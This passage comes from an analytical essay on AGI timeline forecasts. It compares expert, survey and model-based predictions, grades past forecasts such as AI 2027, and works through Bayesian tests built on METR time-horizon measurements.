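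Ord uses three forecasts from 2023 as an example. Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each gave a distribution for when AI could replace people in 99% of the remote jobs that existed then. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal, and he suggests that averaging the three would give a reasonable forecast. By early 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his dates later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

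An average of expert forecasts is only as good as the reasoning behind them, and the AI Futures Project believes that most experts have not thought deeply about when AGI will arrive. Ord's argument also doesn't specify how far to revise a forecast when strong new evidence appears. His essay dates from March 2026, and in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. Both the essay and the interview came before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Still, his range includes about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years.

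Surveys give later dates than the models. Ord notes that timelines in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were about 30% shorter than in the previous year's, but still long. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is more recent, but it used a much stricter definition of AGI.

These are the central dates from forecasts of several different milestones:

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Median |
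|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | May to November 2027 |
| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | AI can automate 99% of AI research | 2032 |
| GATE | 2025 | AGI | 2034 |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

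The researchers surveyed in 2023 had not seen useful coding agents, so we can infer little from their answers about how experts would interpret the evidence from 2026. Online forecasting communities tend to give earlier dates than the respondents to these surveys. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited an aggregate of forecasts from two such communities, Metaculus and Manifold, that put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%.

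Some people who follow the recent evidence closely don't accept the earliest dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In December 2025, Patel had expected AGI to take one or two decades.

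### Evidence, priors or milestones?

Some of the 23-year gap in the table arises because the forecasts are about different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company before anyone sold it, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were forecasting a public product with much broader abilities. A person could consistently expect the first in 2028 and the second much later.

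How much later transformative AI arrives depends on how quickly an automated AI researcher could become an expert in other fields, which the new evidence hardly covers. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, which many people with long timelines already thought AI might automate first. They doubt that an automated researcher could master everything else quickly, because it would need data from outside AI research. METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds about this.

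A variant of the November model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) shows the size of this disagreement. It splits research taste into judging which small experiments will still work at full scale, which researchers can test, and judging whether a better score means the AI is better at real work, which is much harder to test. The model dates top-expert-dominating AI to June 2027 if both improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and to February 2029 if the second improves by only half a standard deviation. ronbodkin argues for the slower rate but has no measurement of it.

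Other disagreements are about evidence, and better data could settle them. Lifland and colleagues think AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Tadepalli suspects that much of the acceleration came from giving researchers more chips for experiments, an explanation METR did not rule out. Tadepalli calculates that doubling those chips relative to the trend would alone make progress 1.24 times as fast. Anthropic could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing how many chips its experiments use.

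Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports. Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. The calculation treats a sevenfold gain in speed as worth about 50 times as many people, because adding researchers in parallel helps less than speeding up existing ones. On the same assumptions, OpenAI staff's willingness to give up 40% of their team implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. However, the OpenAI question compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, so these estimates leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already provided. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly larger than 1.1-fold.

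In August, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same model and data, but their dates for a 90% chance ranged from 2030 to 2070. They differed mostly because of their priors, the beliefs they held before looking at any particular result. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for possible shortages of training data and for unknown flaws in the model, though no benchmark can show how large the allowance for unknown flaws should be. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because his methods agreed.

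Conditional questions can help to separate these causes. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) how likely the rate of AI progress was to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Two people who give the same answer but expect AGI at different times may disagree about how soon AI will match those researchers, which further tests can help to settle. If one answers 10% and the other 70%, they could agree on every test result up to that point and still have very different timelines.

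## What would count against a given timeline

A forecaster with a wide distribution of arrival dates can reconcile it with almost any year's results. Asking in advance which results would count against a forecast is therefore more informative than asking afterward whether the results fit it. A useful test has a date and a measurement that people agreed on beforehand, and its outcome is much more probable under one timeline than under another.

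That last condition is the hardest to meet. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted AI results for the end of 2025. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. People who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 had predicted faster progress than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Although the scores were easy to measure and had a fixed date, they gave little evidence for either timeline over the other.

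A long timeline can be consistent with fast progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil has argued for a timeline of several decades, and Epoch AI traces much of his disagreement with Eli Lifland to their different views on how well benchmarks track progress towards AGI. Practical effects such as revenue might help show which of them is right, but another high benchmark score won't. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

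### Why "no AGI yet" is weak evidence

Every year without AGI is evidence against short timelines, but at first it is very weak evidence. Suppose that on a short timeline, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2033, while on a long timeline the chances are 1%, 5% and 10%. A forecaster who starts out considering the two timelines equally likely should lower the short timeline's probability from 50% to 48% if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, to 34% if it hasn't by the end of 2030, and to 18% if it hasn't by the end of 2033.

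The August forecasts for the Automated Coder in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are a real example of this. Daniel Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, and Lifland about 50%. If it hasn't arrived by then, that will favour Lifland's forecast by about 5 to 1. Its absence in January 2027 would favour neither, because both gave it at most a 10% chance by that date. Since Lifland's distribution doesn't reach 90% until 2070, delay alone can't do much to refute his forecast for decades.

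The Effective Altruism Forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gives a clear date, but nobody can check its prediction before then unless AGI arrives first. Its reasons are easier to test. One is that progress had been slow and incremental, with only a moderate improvement from GPT-4 to o3-mini, a model from early 2025. Time horizons have since grown from about one hour to 27 hours, which counts against that reason, though the prediction may still come true.

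### How dated forecasts have fared

Greenblatt had thought very fast progress was plausible in 2025, which could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. He cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but his probability by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. The 2029 estimate fell more because automation that early depended on the jump that hadn't happened.

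One commenter asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run. That now looks like a fair point. The trend Greenblatt was using that autumn implied a horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and METR reported 27 hours in November. By April he had already raised his estimate back to just under 30%, slightly above where it started.

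*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions to be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in their scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July, with more data, they revised this to about 75%.

The individual results vary widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bug fixes, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted. The grade for time horizons depends on which curve is used. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

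In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same arithmetic at 75% gives August 2027 to about the end of 2028. Slower progress than the scenario describes is not much of a failure for its writers, because 2027 was their most likely year and their medians were later.

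AI's contribution to research was also behind schedule in February, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. The AI Futures Project said in a reply to a comment that this revision had arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. By November, AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario, based on the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. If both measurements are right, AI is speeding up research at a lower level of benchmark ability than the scenario assumed.

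That speed-up was also the clearest failure of the group's model, which had estimated its probability at less than 4%. When the group published the forecast in August, they had said they felt somewhat more confident than before.

Forecasts of slow progress have generally done worse than *AI 2027*. Todd compared several of them, including his own, with the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
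|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

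Company leaders were too optimistic, but most people were too pessimistic by a wider margin. Todd found that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Anthropic reported passing that level in its own work for September 2026, a year after his window ended.

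The slow forecasts were right about the economy. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The evidence therefore counts much less against a forecast that AI will have transformative economic effects in the 2040s than against a forecast that AI would struggle with mathematics until then.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for software shows how easily a correction can overshoot. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), written after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, she raised her guess for the end-of-year time horizon from 24 hours to more than 100. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so that estimate was weak evidence for such a large change. But Opus 4.6 had also solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were longer than eight hours, which is stronger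 evidence.

METR's figure of 27 hours in November is much closer to Cotra's first forecast than to her second. It also fits a rough poll of about a dozen METR staff in late 2025, who on average gave a 68% chance of passing 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance of passing 32 hours. Cotra might reply, perhaps correctly, that she was guessing at what agents could really do and had doubted METR could build tasks hard enough to measure it. But that would make her second forecast very hard to grade.

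### Do revisions show responsiveness?

Greenblatt went from 25% to 15% to almost 30% in about 15 months. A sceptic could say that forecasts which move this much aren't tied to anything. But good forecasts should move when evidence arrives, and there is a way to check whether they move too much. If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, and *p* is the probability they start with, then:

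expected sum of squared changes, until the outcome is known = *p* × (1 − *p*)

For a starting probability of 25%, that is 0.19. Greenblatt's two revisions add up to 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, about a sixth of the total he could expect by 2029. Someone who swung between 20% and 80% every few months would reach that total in one swing. One forecaster's record is weak evidence either way, but these revisions are not unusually large.

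Calibrated forecasters also can't predict which way their timelines will move next. If they expect next month's evidence to shorten their timeline, they should shorten it now. Mowshowitz criticizes the reaction to METR's assessment on these grounds. He thinks people should have made many of the updates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said enough about their internal progress.

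Tadepalli suspects that people update their timelines too fast and mostly in one direction, and calls these updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Some people posted that METR's findings had made them feel physically ill. OpenAI's figures for unassisted success on real tasks came out the same month and point to slower progress. Anyone who shortened their timeline because of METR's findings should then have lengthened it at least a little because of OpenAI's figures.

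Mood can also change much faster than the evidence. Wiblin recalls that GPT-5 was exactly on trend, yet the public thought it was a flop. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying new ones, he described them as a powerful alien tool. The better agents were real evidence, but a view that changes this completely in two months was probably held too confidently.

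The best protection is to write down, before the results come in, what would change one's mind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It judges three of the essay's main predictions to be on track, one clearly wrong (that openly available models would fade), two open and two too early to grade, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

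The AI Futures Project was less constrained in November, when it kept its model's equations and discarded the simulations that didn't fit. The new dates may well be better than the old ones. But if the project can keep the equations after a miss that large, it needs to say what result would make it abandon them.

### A test for November 2027

METR's latest measurements allow a test of whether the recent trend continues. The starting point is 27 hours in November 2026. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 272 hours a year later. If it returns to doubling every seven months, it will be about 89:

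27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 272  and  27 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 89

Suppose METR then reports 100 hours. That is closer to 89, but measurements of this kind are noisy. Assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a spread of 1.6-fold, so that about two-thirds of measurements fall between the true value divided by 1.6 and the true value multiplied by 1.6. The evidence for the slower trend over the faster one is then:

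exp( ((ln(100/272))² − (ln(100/89))²) ÷ (2 × (ln 1.6)²) ) ≈ 9

A forecaster who had thought the two trends equally likely should now give the slower one about 90%.

The spread of 1.6-fold is only an assumption, and it may be too small. The interval for Opus 4.6 implies about 1.9-fold, and ErnestScribbler's figure for a systematic error in the human times was 2.3-fold. An error of that kind mostly cancels out if METR uses the same tasks in both years, but it may not if METR has to replace them. This table shows how much the spread matters:

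| Horizon measured in November 2027 | Evidence if the spread is 1.6-fold | Evidence if the spread is 2.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 125 to 1 for the slower trend | 5 to 1 for the slower trend |
| 100 hours | 9 to 1 for the slower trend | 2 to 1 for the slower trend |
| 155 hours | even | even |
| 200 hours | 4 to 1 for the faster trend | 1.5 to 1 for the faster trend |
| 300 hours | 28 to 1 for the faster trend | 3 to 1 for the faster trend |

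The test also compares only two trends. Doubling every five months would give about 143 hours, and a result of 100 hours would favour seven months over five by only 1.3 to 1. That result would be good evidence that the 3.6-month pace had ended, but it would barely help to identify the new pace.

Checking after six months would provide weaker evidence than checking after a year. At six months, the two predictions are 86 and 49 hours, and even a result exactly on the slower trend would favour it by only 2 to 1. At one year, such a result would favour it by 17 to 1.

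How much a slower trend should change a forecast depends on how strongly the forecaster links the trend to the arrival date. Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if the fast trend continues and 40% if it doesn't. The overall probability is 50% before the test and 42% after a result of 100 hours. The trend has almost certainly slowed, but the forecast moves by only eight percentage points because this forecaster thinks the date depends mostly on other things, such as research judgement or the supply of chips. If the two figures were 80% and 20%, the same result would cut the probability from 50% to 26%. People who disagree about what the trend means should therefore settle those conditional probabilities before the test.

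### Signs with dates attached

The boldest official forecast comes from Anthropic, which told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By that it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. He would count it as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't fully automate AI research, other remote scientific work or most remote office jobs.

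He didn't want to wait that long, so he also worked out what should happen on the way. He took the *AI 2027* scenario and compressed its remaining events into 60% of the time. The result is his reconstruction, since Anthropic hadn't published such a schedule:

| Date | Tasks inside the company that AI usually completes | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | one day of an engineer's work | 1.8-fold |
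| June 2026 | two weeks | almost 3-fold |
| September 2026 | many months | about 5-fold |
| December 2026 | all research engineering | not stated here |

To compare these milestones with METR's figures, Greenblatt suggested halving the measured horizon, because work inside a company is harder than METR's tasks. Halving METR's 27 hours gives 13.5, which is between the March and June milestones but much closer to March. On this measure, AI was about seven months behind the schedule in November.

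AI was less far behind schedule on speeding up research than on time horizons. If it made Anthropic's progress 1.8 times as fast in October, Greenblatt's rule of thumb implies that researchers were about 2.9 times as productive, which is roughly what the schedule called for in June. The forecast therefore looks likely to fail, but by less than time horizons alone would suggest. Greenblatt adds that if Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, one failure shouldn't count heavily against its judgement.

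Another forecaster proposed a rule in early 2025, when their own median for AGI was about seven years away. It concerned jobs that good software engineers finish in eight hours without knowing the project, chosen to resemble real work. On short timelines, AI should succeed at 70% of these within three to five years, which means between 2028 and 2030. If AI was still far from doing so, the forecaster would work out how long the trend would take to reach 64 hours and adopt a much later date:

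new median wait for AGI = 3 × time until the horizon reaches 64 hours

It is too early to apply the rule, but a trial run shows how much the result depends on the choice of data. If METR's 27-hour horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 64 hours in four and a half months, and tripling that time puts AGI around the start of 2028. OpenAI's success rates imply a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes that doubles every five months, which puts AGI in late 2032. OpenAI's data fit the rule better because it specifies realistic work, but 2032 is probably too late because OpenAI's task times are for people who presumably know their projects.

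These are some of the other dates that forecasters have given:

| Date | Observation | What it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Horizons still double every three to four months | The prediction in *METR Time Horizons* that growth would return to its older pace |
| Start of 2028 | No model has an 80% horizon of one month | Greenblatt's route to fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 |
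| End of 2028 | Nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Mowshowitz's current view, though he would not be shocked |
| 1 January 2030 | AGI exists | *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* |

The second row needs care. In August 2025 Greenblatt estimated only a 25% chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, and thought that AI would probably need more than another year after that to automate research engineering. At METR's current rate, AI would reach that horizon in about May 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. For both that forecast and Greenblatt's estimate of the lag to be right, horizons would have to grow much faster than they do now. If 2027 ends with the horizon still on the 3.6-month trend and no automated researcher, that would count against the project's forecast but would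 not be evidence of a slowdown.

Competition between companies may provide a test that doesn't rely on time horizons. If AI now drives AI research, the companies with the strongest internal models should be extending their lead. Tadepalli points out that Google reported much weaker research automation than METR found at Anthropic, yet its newest models have caught up with competitors that seemed far ahead six months earlier. Tadepalli concedes that Google may still be behind on unreleased models. But if Google stays level with Anthropic through 2027 without a similar speed-up, that would be a good reason to doubt that AI's help is decisive.

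### What blurs a test

The test for November 2027 might be impossible to run. To measure a horizon near 272 hours, METR would need tasks of about that length and longer. Timing three people on each of thirty such tasks would take about 12 working years. METR could estimate the human times instead, but the result would be much less certain, and the evidence would be more like the right-hand column of the table than the left.

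Very long tasks may also be easier to divide than short ones. Cotra notes that a project that takes months is often a collection of shorter jobs, whereas several people can't usefully split the job of fixing one bug. If agents could divide such projects well enough, a model that reliably did 80-hour tasks might manage much longer ones too. The measured horizon could then rise far beyond 272 hours without a comparable increase in ability.

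Forecasters also have to agree on which models count. METR warns that it may measure a model some time after its release or not at all, and its regular figures cover only public models. If a prediction fails on those models, the forecaster can say that a company has a stronger one internally, or that a weak model came from old hardware. Both claims are often true, but a prediction isn't testable if the forecaster can use either one after the fact. Specifying "the best public model that METR has measured by 31 December 2027" removes the problem, though it may grade some forecasts a little harshly.

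Redactions are harder to work around, because outsiders who haven't seen the figures can't say in advance which ones would have contradicted METR's conclusion. METR says that even people who saw the redacted evidence about Anthropic could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Naam wants Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has released. Success rates by task length from both companies, updated every few months, would test the claim that Anthropic is simply further ahead.

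A deliberate pause would interrupt nearly all of these tests, because the absence of AGI would then reveal almost nothing about whether short timelines had been right. Forecasters could still be graded on results from before the pause, which is another reason to prefer predictions about next year to predictions about when AGI will arrive. Partial slowdowns are harder to interpret, because a company might quietly hold a model back for safety, or say that it had when the model was merely disappointing, and outsiders would see the same gap in releases either way.
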